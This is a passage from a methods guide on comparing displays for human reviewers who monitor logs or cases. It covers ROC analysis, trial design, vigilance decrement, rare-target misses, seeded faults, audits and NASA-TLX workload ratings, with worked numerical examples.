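The old display's points should lie on both sides of the false-alarm rate at which the displays are compared, as they do here, because extending a curve beyond the data makes the comparison depend on assumptions again. Measuring very low false-alarm rates also takes many sound cases. At a rate of 1%, 200 sound cases produce only about two false alarms, too few to locate a point on the curve precisely.

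### Forced choice between two cases

In a forced-choice test, the reviewer sees one faulty and one sound case and has to say which is faulty. The reviewer doesn't decide whether to flag, so readiness to flag cannot affect the score. The proportion correct equals the area under the ROC curve, apart from measurement error. When Brady and colleagues simulated such a test for Tim and John, Tim was right 87.8% of the time and John 78.9%, which ranks them correctly.

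Position can still bias the answers. Brady and colleagues cite studies in which some people judged only the left-hand item, or answered without looking at both. The faulty case should appear on each side half the time, and the analyst should check that reviewers chose each side about equally often.

For monitoring, forced choice is best used to screen several display designs quickly. It makes the reviewer read twice as much per decision, and real cases do not arrive in pairs with exactly one fault. It also gives no false-alarm rate, so it cannot show how many faults a reviewer would catch per hour.

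### Time limits

When accuracy and reading time both change, the team can set the viewing time. Reviewers see each case for 10, 20, 40 or 80 seconds and then have to answer, which gives a curve of accuracy against time for each display. The team can compare these curves without deciding how many seconds to count for each error, as a combined speed-accuracy score would require.

Suppose reviewers working at their own pace take 40 seconds with the old display and reach a d_a of 1.8, but take 25 seconds with the new one and reach 1.6. If reviewers limited to 25 seconds with the old display reach 1.4, the new display is better at that speed. If they reach 1.6, the new display has only made people work faster.

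Time limits can change how people read, however. Someone who knows that 10 seconds remain will skim for the likeliest fault. Mixing the limits at random prevents this planning, but people can plan in real work, so a trial should also include some cases without a limit.

### When two ROC curves cross

Brady and colleagues note that one display can be better for strict reviewers and worse for lenient ones when the spreads of suspicion differ. Suppose the mean suspicion of faulty cases is 1.5 with a spread of 1 on the old display, and 2 with a spread of 2 on the new one. The new display makes some faults obvious but makes others harder to see.

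| False-alarm rate | Hits, old display | Hits, new display |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 44% |
| 5% | 44% | 57% |
| 16% | 69% | 69% |
| 30% | 84% | 77% |

The old display has a larger area under the curve than the new one (0.86 against 0.81) and would also score higher in a forced-choice test. But an organisation that can tolerate only 5% false alarms would catch 13 percentage points more of the faults with the new display. It should compare the displays only over the range of false-alarm rates it expects to use.

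If the curves cross inside that range, neither display is better across all of it. The team can calculate the expected loss from errors for each display at its best criterion and choose the display with the lower loss. If the range is wide because teams have different needs, they may reasonably keep different displays.

Many crossings between ROC curves don't matter. Two curves fitted with the normal model always cross somewhere if their slopes differ, often at a false-alarm rate nobody would use, such as 99.9%. A crossing near the edge of the data may also be due to chance, so the confidence interval for the difference in hit rate at each relevant false-alarm rate is a better guide than the fitted curves.

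### A complete trial

The fairest comparison uses the same reviewers and the same cases for both displays, but no reviewer should see a case twice, because they might remember it. The team can divide the cases into two sets, A and B, each with the same number of faulty and sound cases, and assign the reviewers at random to four equal groups:

| Group | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old display, set A | New display, set B |
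| 2 | Old display, set B | New display, set A |
| 3 | New display, set A | Old display, set B |
| 4 | New display, set B | Old display, set A |

Each display then comes first equally often, and each case appears equally often on each display, so fatigue, practice and an easy set of cases cannot favour one display overall. Levi and colleagues also rotated their word lists so that each word was old for some people and new for others. A team that plants faults can do the same by showing some reviewers the sound version of a log and others the faulty version. Reviewers need to practise with the new display beforehand, or the trial will partly measure their unfamiliarity with it.

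The analysis has to allow for differences among both reviewers and cases. If 30 reviewers each judge the same 40 faulty cases, there are 1,200 judgements but still only 40 faults, and the display may happen to suit a few of them. A regression model with random effects for reviewers and cases treats both as samples from larger populations. In its simplest form, the model is

z(probability of a flag) = a + b·x + g·n + h·x·n + reviewer and case effects

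Here x is ½ for a faulty case and −½ for a sound one, and n is 1 for the new display and 0 for the old. Without the random effects, the old display has z(H) = a + b/2 and z(F) = a − b/2, so its d′ is b and its criterion is −a. The new display changes d′ by h and the criterion by −g. The random effects should let the benefit of the new display vary across reviewers and across cases.

On its own, h has the same flaw as any comparison of two d′ values. If reviewers give ratings, the analyst can extend the model to include a cut-off for each rating and a separate spread for faulty cases on each display, then calculate each display's hit rate at the agreed false-alarm rate.

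The sample size needed depends on how much the benefit varies. The table gives the smallest gain in d′ that a trial would detect about 80% of the time. Its figures are based on invented but plausible assumptions that the true benefit has a standard deviation of 0.3 across reviewers and 0.5 across faulty cases, that there are 200 sound cases, and that reviewers start at 80% hits and 12% false alarms.

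| Reviewers | 40 faulty cases | 200 faulty cases |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 24 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 48 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0.22 | 0.10 |

With 40 faulty cases, a study could not reliably detect a gain in d′ smaller than 0.22, however many reviewers it used. Using 24 reviewers and 200 faulty cases seems a reasonable compromise. Each reviewer would need 3 hours and 20 minutes at 30 seconds a case. This design could reliably detect a gain of 0.26. For a reviewer who starts with a d′ of 2, that gain would raise hits from 64% to 73% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

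Before the trial starts, the team should write down the false-alarm rate for the comparison, the smallest worthwhile gain, the rules for excluding reviewers, and the date or number of cases at which the trial will stop. Levi and colleagues fixed their exclusion rules from pilot tests, so they could not choose rules to suit the results.

The team also needs to choose its measure in advance, especially if it wants to know who benefits most. Suppose novices go from 60% hits and 40% false alarms to 70% and 30%, while experts go from 80% and 20% to 90% and 10%, with no change in criterion for either group. Both groups gain ten points in percent correct, but d′ rises by 0.54 for the novices and 0.88 for the experts. The display therefore helps both groups equally when measured by percent correct, but helps experts more when measured by d′.

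The decision rule can then be quite short:

| Result at the agreed false-alarm rate | Decision |
|---|---|
| The whole interval for the gain in hits is above the smallest worthwhile gain, and reviewers catch more faults per hour | Adopt the new display |
| Hits are equal within the agreed margin, and review takes less time | Adopt it for speed |
| Hits and time are equal within the agreed margins, although reviewers flagged more with the new display | Keep the old display, and ask for more flags if they are worth their cost |
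| The interval includes both no gain and a worthwhile gain | Make no decision until there is more data, collected under a plan set beforehand |
| The curves cross within the working range | Choose by expected cost |

The rule should include faults caught per hour because extra time per case can offset a real gain in hits. Suppose one case in a hundred is faulty, reading a case takes 30 seconds and following up a flag takes five minutes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, raising the hit rate from 64% to 73% raises the faults caught per hour from 0.49 to 0.56. If the new display also adds six seconds of reading per case, the figure falls to 0.50.

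## Long watches and rare faults

In the trial described above, which lasts less than half a working day, every reviewer sees as many faulty cases as sound ones. Ordinary monitoring goes on for months, and perhaps one case in a hundred is faulty. Both differences matter because people usually catch a smaller share of faults late in a long watch, and also when faults are rare.

A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0 during a trial catches 77% of the faults and raises false alarms on 23% of the sound cases. If the same reviewer's c rises to 0.75 at work, where almost every case is sound, the hit rate falls to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 6.7%. The trial would then have measured d′ correctly but overstated the hit rate at work by 27 percentage points. A trial comparing two displays could also favour the wrong one if their ROC curves cross between those two false-alarm rates. A one-hour trial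 would not measure the benefit of a display that mainly keeps people alert in the third hour.

A team can still trust the sensitivity it measured in a short trial if long watches and rare faults change only the criterion, but not if they reduce sensitivity. Psychologists have argued for more than sixty years about which of these happens.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why radar operators in the British Air Force were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he imitated the operators' work with a pointer that moved like a clock hand over a blank white background. Observers watched the pointer for two hours and had to report its occasional double jumps. Their detections fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly afterwards, a decline called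 the vigilance decrement.

Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the 75 years of research that followed. Mackworth had already found that giving observers a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove their decline, while urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Most early studies counted only detections. Many researchers treated false reports as guesses and corrected for them with a formula. At a symposium in 1961, Donald Broadbent presented confidence ratings that didn't fit the guessing account, and suggested that observers might be demanding more evidence as a watch went on.

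### Stricter criterion or lost sensitivity?

Two papers from 1963 disagreed about whether d′ falls during a watch. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers became stricter over time but d′ did not fall. However, detections did not fall in their study either, so there was no decrement to explain. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch a steadily moving clock hand for brief pauses and found that d′ did fall. It fell even in a forced-choice version of the task, where readiness to report plays no part, which strengthens their evidence.

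Broadbent and Gregory ran another experiment in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, some flashes were slightly brighter than the rest, and observers chose among four answers (yes or no, sure or not sure). Again d′ held steady. They proposed that sensitivity falls only when a task demands difficult sensory adjustments. Klein and Feltmate find this very unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell at every level of difficulty from a d′ of 3.0 down to 1.0, and Broadbent and Gregory's tasks were in the middle of that range. But two tasks with the same d′ can still strain the eyes differently, so this objection may be a little hasty.

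By 1977 Swets could draw on about 30 newer applications of signal detection theory to vigilance, roughly half of them industrial. The criterion almost always became stricter, and this often explained the whole fall in detections. When d′ fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. A drop of that size, from 2 to 1.6, would reduce the hit rate from 64% to 48% if the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%.

Raja Parasuraman tried to identify which tasks cause the loss. In a "simultaneous" task, everything the observer needs to compare is present at once, as when listening for a tone within a burst of noise. In a "successive" task, the observer has to compare each event with a remembered standard, such as the usual loudness of a tone. Parasuraman's survey of earlier studies found declines in sensitivity only in successive tasks where events came fast, about one every 2.5 seconds or less. An experiment then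 tested both kinds of task at two speeds, 15 and 30 sounds a minute. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but d′ fell only in the fast successive one.

A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues contradicted this simple rule. It covered 138 conditions from 42 studies dated 1980 to 1992. The mean effect was 0.71, and the great majority of conditions showed some loss of sensitivity. They also separated sensory tasks, in which the signal is a physical change such as a dimmer light, from cognitive tasks, which use letters, digits or other symbols. The table gives the mean effect for each combination, with the number of conditions in brackets.

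| Task | Signal | Slow events | Fast events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Sensory | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Simultaneous | Cognitive | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Successive | Sensory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Successive | Cognitive | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

Under Parasuraman's rule, only fast successive tasks should show a loss, but fast simultaneous tasks with sensory signals showed an equally large one. Event rate still mattered for some combinations of task and signal. In successive sensory tasks, for example, the predicted effect rose from near zero at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest.

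The 0.71 is the size of the loss relative to the noise in the measurements, not a drop of 0.71 in d′. See and colleagues divided the change in sensitivity by the square root of an error term from each study's statistical analysis. There is also little evidence on monitoring tasks such as reading logs, where symbols arrive slowly, because only four of the 138 conditions resemble that.

### False alarms near zero and lapses of attention

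Thomson and colleagues later argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity in modern vigilance tasks is an artefact. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms. But *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains that false alarms in classic tasks are often so rare at the start that they have no room to fall. Only the hits drop, which looks like a loss of sensitivity.

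Suppose an observer has a true d′ of 3 throughout a watch and judges 100 faulty and 100 sound cases in each half. In the first half, the observer's threshold gives a 69% hit rate and a 0.6% false-alarm rate. In the second half, a stricter threshold gives 50% and 0.1%. The most likely number of false alarms in each half is zero. With zero false alarms in both halves, the log-linear correction gives a measured d′ that falls from 3.07 to 2.58, although only the threshold has changed.

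To test the argument, Thomson and colleagues asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. The other words all named everyday objects for one group, but for a second group some named animals without four legs. These were easy to confuse with the targets and so produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the analysis included every word. When it included only the targets and the confusable animals, the criterion still became stricter but sensitivity no longer fell.

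Fraulini and colleagues replied that the argument had theoretical and methodological faults, and Klein and Feltmate agree with them that it ignores large parts of the literature. The floor effect is a problem for any study with almost no false alarms, but it can't explain the 1963 forced-choice result or the results of studies in which false alarms were common.

Harold Jerison and Ronald Pickett pointed out in 1963 that an observer may stop attending to the display for a while. The observer flags nothing during such a lapse, so hits and false alarms fall in the same proportion. For example, a reviewer with 80% hits and 12% false alarms has a d′ of 2.02 and a c of 0.17. If this reviewer's mind wanders during a fifth of the cases, the rates fall to 64% and 9.6%, which gives a measured d′ of 1.66 and a c of 0.47. The reviewer appears to have become less sensitive and stricter, though neither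 changed in the cases the reviewer actually read.

Researchers can distinguish lapses from a stricter criterion or a loss of sensitivity by varying how obvious the signals are. An observer who is paying attention should catch nearly all of the most obvious ones, so missing those suggests lapses. The first study to use this approach found evidence of all three. When other researchers applied it to a larger dataset, they found evidence of lapses rather than lost sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues also report that only the findings of a stricter criterion and lapses have held up in later studies.

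A 2026 experiment in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* suggests how much the decline depends on people's engagement. People did a vigilance task for 18 minutes. Their d′ fell by 1.09 standard deviations of the individual changes without feedback, and by 0.40 with periodic feedback. Feedback also reduced the shift towards a stricter criterion. If tired senses fully explained the decline, feedback should not have helped so much, though the d′ measured in this kind of task could include lapses.

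### A task with more room for false alarms

Skinner and Giesbrecht propose to study the vigilance decrement with the Continuous Temporal Expectancy Task. People watch a stream of images and respond only to the 10% that stay on the screen for 1,120 milliseconds instead of the usual 800. Detections start to fall within about three minutes, so an experimenter can produce the decrement several times in one session and collect far more data than from a single two-hour watch.

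Existing versions of this task also produce few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht therefore suggest making people more willing to respond, through more frequent targets, different instructions or different rewards, but they report no data from such a design. They also note that rare targets allow only a coarse measurement of change over time, and that response times in the task have no clear interpretation. In Parasuraman's scheme, the task is a fast successive one, the kind in which he expected sensitivity to fall. A loss of d′ in it would be some evidence about watching a rapid stream of alerts, but weaker evidence about reading one log every half minute.

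When Don Norman suggested changing vigilance experiments so that people would make more false alarms, Jerison objected that this might remove the features that made the task worth studying. Monitors at real desks often raise few false alarms. Klein and Feltmate think the field needs both well-controlled and realistic experiments, and doubt that one theory will explain every vigilance decrement. They conclude that low false-alarm rates and lapses can each make sensitivity appear to fall when it has not, but that this does not justify rejecting a real loss in all situations. They want researchers to repeat the work of Parasuraman and of See and colleagues with methods that avoid both artefacts.

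### Learning that faults are rare

One explanation for the stricter criterion is that observers start a watch expecting too many signals, then flag less as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this account. If it is right, part of the vigilance decrement comes from people adapting to the job rather than from fatigue.

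European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, reports an experiment in which 71 professional screeners worked for an hour, some with a break every 20 minutes and some without. Each did the test twice, once with threats in 50% of the bags and once with threats in 12.5%. Sensitivity, measured by d_a, did not fall during the hour, and breaks did not affect it, although screeners without breaks reported more distress. After the first 20 minutes, the criterion became stricter when threats were rarer and more lenient when they were common, then stayed steady. The screeners had been told the prevalence at the start, but their criterion still took time to adjust. A 20-minute display trial may therefore end before its reviewers have settled into a criterion.

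Buser then analysed four months of real screening, in which 22 screeners inspected bags from a remote room for up to an hour at a time. They viewed about 250,000 images, more than 6,000 of which contained an artificial threat. The hit rate fell with time only when screeners were handling many images per minute. The share of bags they sent for a manual search also fell, and they decided slightly faster. Buser attributes this to screeners saving effort by becoming stricter about which bags they flagged, though lapses of attention would also lower both rates. The screeners were free to stop when tired, and sessions averaged about 35 minutes, so the longest ones came from people who felt able to continue. In an earlier field study that Buser cites, screeners could not stop when tired. Their hit rate fell by two percentage points over 30 minutes, again only under high load, defined as more than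 5.4 images a minute.

### Rare targets in visual search

Vigilance experiments mostly use brief signals that an observer can miss by looking away. A mammogram or a log stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) points out. Radiologists still look for rare targets, since three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it.

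Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested whether rarity alone causes misses in this kind of search. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025), misses rose from 7% to 30% when they reduced the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%. Researchers have since found the same effect with mammograms, skin lesions, baggage and driving hazards.

The extra misses come mostly from a shift in the criterion. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) varied prevalence in a smooth wave over 1,000 simulated bags. The criterion and the time people took to declare a bag clear both followed prevalence, while d′ did not change. When 98% of the bags contained a target, people made more false alarms and became much slower to declare a bag clear. In some other baggage experiments, d′ was higher when targets were rare. Buser found the same thing, but considers it implausible that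 screeners become better and faster at detecting threats when there are fewer of them. The more likely cause is unequal spread (the ROC slope was about 0.65), which makes d′ rise as people become stricter.

Wolfe's group describes separate thresholds for how much evidence a person needs to call an item a target and how long the person searches before giving up. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and give up sooner. A trial in which half of the cases are faulty can therefore overstate the hit rate and the reading time per case, both of which are used to calculate faults caught per hour.

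In Fleck and Mitroff's (2007) experiments, many misses of rare targets were hasty key presses by people who knew a target was there and who fixed the mistake when they could correct their last answer. This seems a good reason to put an undo button on any review tool. But haste does not explain everything, because when targets were very common in Wolfe and Van Wert's experiment, people did not rush the answer they gave most often.

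In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each comparison used the same kind of search in two conditions, with targets in 1% to 30% of trials in one and 40% to 60% in the other. The criterion was stricter at low prevalence by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37 that includes zero. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in the criterion, so selective publication may have inflated the 1.80. Caruso and colleagues also could not get data for more than half of the eligible comparisons. Even so, they expect almost any new study to find a shift in the same direction.

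The shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. At low prevalence, that feedback mostly confirms that a passed case was sound, so people learn to keep passing cases. Some experiments without feedback have found no shift. In others, people who sorted items one at a time into categories became more lenient as one category grew rare. Most monitors seldom hear about the cases they pass, so they probably become less strict than people in laboratory studies with constant feedback. A team should measure its reviewers' criterion on the job instead of using a figure from the literature.

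Few studies have tested prevalence below 1%, where monitoring often takes place. The meta-analysis excluded such conditions, and most of its low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* used millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very bad at detecting the rarest items. Overall prevalence can hide this problem, because one kind of fault may appear in only one case out of 2,000 even if 3% of all cases have a fault.

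These results support using a short trial with many faults and confidence ratings to compare sensitivity between displays, at least for faults that are not extremely rare. Hit rates, false-alarm rates and reading times need to be measured during ordinary shifts.

### Seeded test cases

An organisation can measure hit rates during ordinary work by adding faulty cases of its own to the stream. Airports do this with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. Typically 1% to 4% of bags receive one. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was artificial. It records each artificial threat as a hit or a miss, and European screeners whose hit rate is too low must take extra training.

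Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, examined about 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners found 79% of those items. A screener whose hit rate on artificial threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Hit rates on artificial threats are therefore related to real detection. But screeners detected more of the artificial threats than of the real ones, so these hit rates are better for comparing people or periods than for estimating how many real threats get through.

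One reason may be that some artificial threats look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats the system had placed among loose items in a tray, and 8% for those it had placed in a bag. If screeners always caught the unrealistic third and caught 70% of the rest, the measured hit rate would be 80%. Worse, they might learn to look for the flaws instead of the threats. Planted faults in logs or code carry the same risk, and using real faults from past cases would reduce it.

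Seeding also makes faults more common. If one real case in 1,000 is faulty and a team seeds another 2%, reviewers see about 21 times as many faults. Airports want this, because seeing threats more often should make screeners more willing to report one. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for misses of rare targets. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful misses are compared with false alarms. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting extra test cases did no better than having two people read each image. A team that compares two displays should seed both at the same rate and expect the hit rate to fall if it later stops seeding.

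A team also needs a false-alarm rate to interpret a seeded hit rate. The airport system could not measure one, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. If someone follows up every flag and records the result, the team can calculate the false-alarm rate from its real cases.

### How many seeded faults are enough

The standard error of a hit rate H measured on n faults is

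SE(H) = √[H(1 − H)/n]

With a true hit rate of 70% and 20 seeded faults, the standard error of the measured hit rate is √(0.21/20), or about 10 percentage points. A reviewer who really catches 70% could score 50% or 90% by chance. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 0.21/0.05² = 84 seeded faults.

Collecting seeded faults takes time. The strict reviewer in the running example reviews about 70 cases an hour, so seeding faults in 2% of cases supplies about 1.4 faults an hour.

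| Seeded faults | Standard error at a 70% hit rate | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 points | 14 |
| 84 | 5 points | 60 |
| 525 | 2 points | 375 |

Comparing two displays takes more faults than measuring one, because both hit rates vary by chance. With 84 different faults on each display, the standard error of the difference is 7 percentage points, so the hit rates must differ by about 14 points to clearly exceed chance variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80%, a team needs about 290 faults per display. The team can pool results from many reviewers, but showing the same few faults repeatedly adds less information than the formula assumes, and reviewers may come to recognise them.

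Ranking individual reviewers is harder than measuring a team. Buser and colleagues calculated how many images of artificial threats each screener had to see before 70% of the variation in hit rates reflected real differences between screeners. The number rose from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last because hit rates had climbed towards the maximum and the screeners had become more alike. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. They also recommend at least 80% real variation before a score affects someone's job, which required between 159 and 324 images.

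### When only flagged cases are checked

Many organisations investigate the cases that reviewers flag but never recheck the ones that reviewers pass, so they don't count the misses. In medicine, the resulting error is called verification bias.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are faulty and a reviewer has a 50% hit rate and a 6.7% false-alarm rate. The reviewer flags 50 faulty cases and 663 sound ones. Follow-up confirms the 50 faults, and the organisation knows of no others, so the reviewer seems to have caught every fault. If complaints later reveal five of the 50 missed faults, the apparent hit rate is still 50/55, or 91%. The estimated false-alarm rate is almost exactly right because nearly all the passed cases are sound, which makes the error in the hit rate easy to overlook.

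The remedy is to audit a random sample of the passed cases. Here the reviewer passed 9,287 cases, 50 of them faulty. An audit of 2,000 would find about 11 faults. Scaling up by 9,287/2,000 gives an estimate of about 50 missed faults, and therefore a hit rate of 50%.

The estimate is rough because missed faults are rare. One standard error either side of it spans hit rates from 44% to 58% with 2,000 audited cases, and from 38% to 71% with 500. If a careful audit takes five minutes a case, the larger sample takes 167 hours and the smaller one 42. Audits are therefore a poor way to detect small differences between displays, which seeded faults can do in much less time. But audits can uncover kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant, and they show whether the seeded hit rate roughly matches the real one.

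Reviewers' confidence ratings can make an audit more efficient. The team samples more heavily from cases that a reviewer passed with some doubt, and weights each fault it finds by the inverse of the chance of selecting that case. A fault counts as two missed faults if the team audited one in two cases in that group, and as 20 if it audited one in 20. Every passed case needs some chance of selection, including those that the reviewer was sure about, because the audit can't find faults in cases it never samples.

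Auditors can miss faults too. In this example, only about one in 186 of the passed cases is faulty, so an auditor who reads only those cases sees faults even less often than the original reviewer did. Mixing in known faulty cases, without telling the auditor which they are, makes faults less rare and also measures how many the auditor catches. If the auditor finds 80% of the known faults, the team can divide the number of new faults found by 0.8 to estimate how many the audited cases contain, provided that the known and new faults are about equally hard to find.

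## Workload scales and what they add

Seeded faults and audits can show how many faults reviewers catch on ordinary shifts, but not how hard they work to catch them. Reviewers may have the same hits, false alarms and reading time on two displays even though one takes far more effort. Researchers usually measure effort by asking people about it, most often with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) report in *Synthetic TLX* that nearly 10% of the papers at CHI 2024, a leading human-computer interaction conference, used it.

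Hart and Staveland's 1988 chapter *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, which introduced the questionnaire, defines workload as the burden on a person of reaching a particular level of performance. Workload depends on the person as well as the task, so a log that an expert reviews easily may exhaust a novice who catches the same faults.

### Six scales and one score

After a task, the person marks six scales, each a line with 20 equal intervals that give a rating from 0 to 100. The person then sees the scale names in pairs and picks the one from each pair that contributed more to the workload. Six scales make 15 pairs, and the number of times the person picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. NASA's manual defines the overall score as the sum of the weighted ratings divided by 15. The ratings and weights below are for an invented log reviewer.

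| Scale | What it asks | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | How much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | How much physical activity it took | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | How much time pressure the pace created | 55 | 4 | 220 |
| Performance | How successful the person feels, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
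| Effort | How hard the person had to work to perform that well | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | How irritated, stressed or discouraged the person felt | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Total | | 270 | 15 | 865 |

The weighted score is 865/15, or about 58. The raw TLX leaves out the pairs and averages the six ratings, which gives 270/6, or 45. More than half of the gap comes from giving physical demand a sixth of the weight, even in a desk job. A raw score from one study of desk work therefore cannot be compared directly with a weighted score from another.

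Many researchers now use the raw version because comparing the pairs takes time and the benefit is unclear. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, reviewed 550 studies, 29 of which had compared the two versions. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, and Hart concluded that users could choose either version. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) defends the full procedure, arguing that the raw and weighted averages can differ greatly in particular cases.

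*Weight watchers* points out that anyone who answers the 15 pairs consistently must give the top scale a weight of 5/15, or 0.33, whether it matters slightly more than the next scale or ten times as much. Weights can also change between displays. If the invented reviewer swapped the weights of mental demand and performance, the score would fall by six points even though every rating stayed the same. NASA's developers found that collecting separate weights for each version of a task made the score only slightly more sensitive. For a comparison of two displays, the raw score and the six separate ratings seem enough.

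### What counts as a high score

Nobody has established a "redline", a score above which workload is too high, but published scores show what is usual. In 2015 Rebecca Grier collected more than 1,000 scores from over 200 publications. The median was about 50, a quarter were below about 37, and a quarter were above about 60.

Hertzum's *How Demanding Is Healthcare Work?* combined 87 studies of clinicians. In the 37 studies done in real workplaces, the mean workload score was 49, with nurses at 63 and physicians at 40. A reviewer who scores 60 is reporting about as much workload as the average nurse in those studies.

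Hart and Staveland warn that comparing workload scores across different kinds of task is not generally meaningful, because people have no common standard of low, medium and high workload. They found that people agree much more about which tasks are harder than about the scores. A difference in scores between two displays in the same trial is therefore more informative than how far either score is from 50.

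### Effort, spare capacity and endurance

Suppose effective throughput is 0.48 faults caught an hour with either of two displays, but reviewers report a workload of 65 with the old one and 40 with the new one. The lower rating suggests that reviewers have more spare capacity with the new display, which they could use to answer a colleague's question or cope with a sudden rush of alerts. They may also be able to keep up the same performance for longer.

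The second possibility could affect throughput on a full shift. Suppose the hit rate with the old display falls from 69% to 55% after two hours, while the false-alarm rate stays at 6.7%. With the earlier reading and follow-up times, catches fall from 0.48 to 0.38 an hour. Over a four-hour shift, the monitor would then make about 10% fewer catches with the old display than with the new one, but a one-hour trial would show no difference.

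A display that people rate as less demanding may help them perform well for longer. Hart and Staveland note that people who feel overloaded may drop tasks, answer hastily or settle for poorer performance, even when the task is not objectively demanding. But a lower workload rating is not itself evidence that performance will last. A team that wants to claim that a display improves endurance needs to measure hits and false alarms late in a long shift.

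### When ratings and performance disagree

Workload ratings and performance can move in opposite directions, and in 1988 Yei-Yu Yeh and Christopher Wickens proposed an explanation. Trying harder often improves performance, but it also raises perceived workload. Ratings are also especially sensitive to demands on working memory, such as keeping several tasks or parts of a display in mind, while performance depends more on whether tasks compete for the same mental resources. A display that spreads a case across five panels might therefore feel much harder to use without changing the hit rate, at least for an hour.

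Peter Hancock and Gerald Matthews later distinguished three relations between workload and performance. The two can change together as expected, they can change in conflicting ways, or one can change while the other stays the same. All three could occur in monitoring. A clearer display may reduce workload and increase hits, while a bonus for catches may increase both. A reviewer who accepts every recommendation from an AI system may report very little workload while missing every fault that the system misses.

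Watch-keeping is the best-known example of a job that feels harder than it looks. Hart cites work by Warm, Dember and Hancock showing that waiting for a rare signal can impose an extremely high workload because it is boring, even though the observer seems to be doing almost nothing. In Buser's hour-long baggage test, screeners without breaks also reported more distress, although their sensitivity did not fall. So a display that leaves the reviewer with less to do won't necessarily make the job feel easier, and workload ratings may even rise if the remaining work is mostly waiting.

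### Criticisms of the ratings

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey argue in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* that the ratings don't support either way of combining them. The problem arises if the ratings are ordinal, meaning that a higher number indicates more of something but equal gaps between numbers don't indicate equal differences.

Suppose a reviewer rates the old display 80 for mental demand and 20 for frustration, and rates the new one 55 for both. The old display averages 50 and the new one 55, so the old one seems easier. If only the order of the ratings is meaningful, the new display's 55s could be replaced with 45s, which also lie between 20 and 80. The new display would then average 45 and seem easier.

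This reversal is possible only because the two scales disagree. If a reviewer rates the new display lower on all six scales, its average stays lower under any rescaling that keeps the order. Evaluators can therefore analyze each scale separately with rank-based tests, and be suspicious of the overall score when the scales conflict.

Researchers also disagree about what the scales measure. The six ratings often rise and fall together, which Hart takes as a sign that they reflect the same underlying thing. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock are more doubtful in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* Ratings, bodily signals and performance often don't match, so there may be no single quantity called workload behind all three. Other critics think the TLX mainly records how difficult a task seems. According to NASA's instructions, people use the word "workload" differently, and some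 assume the workload must have been low if they did well.

*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* defends concepts such as workload on practical grounds. On an operational view, a workload score does not have to correspond to anything real, as long as it predicts something useful. That is a reasonable standard for choosing a display, but the evaluator then has to show that lower scores predict fewer late misses or faster responses to emergencies at the particular desk being studied.

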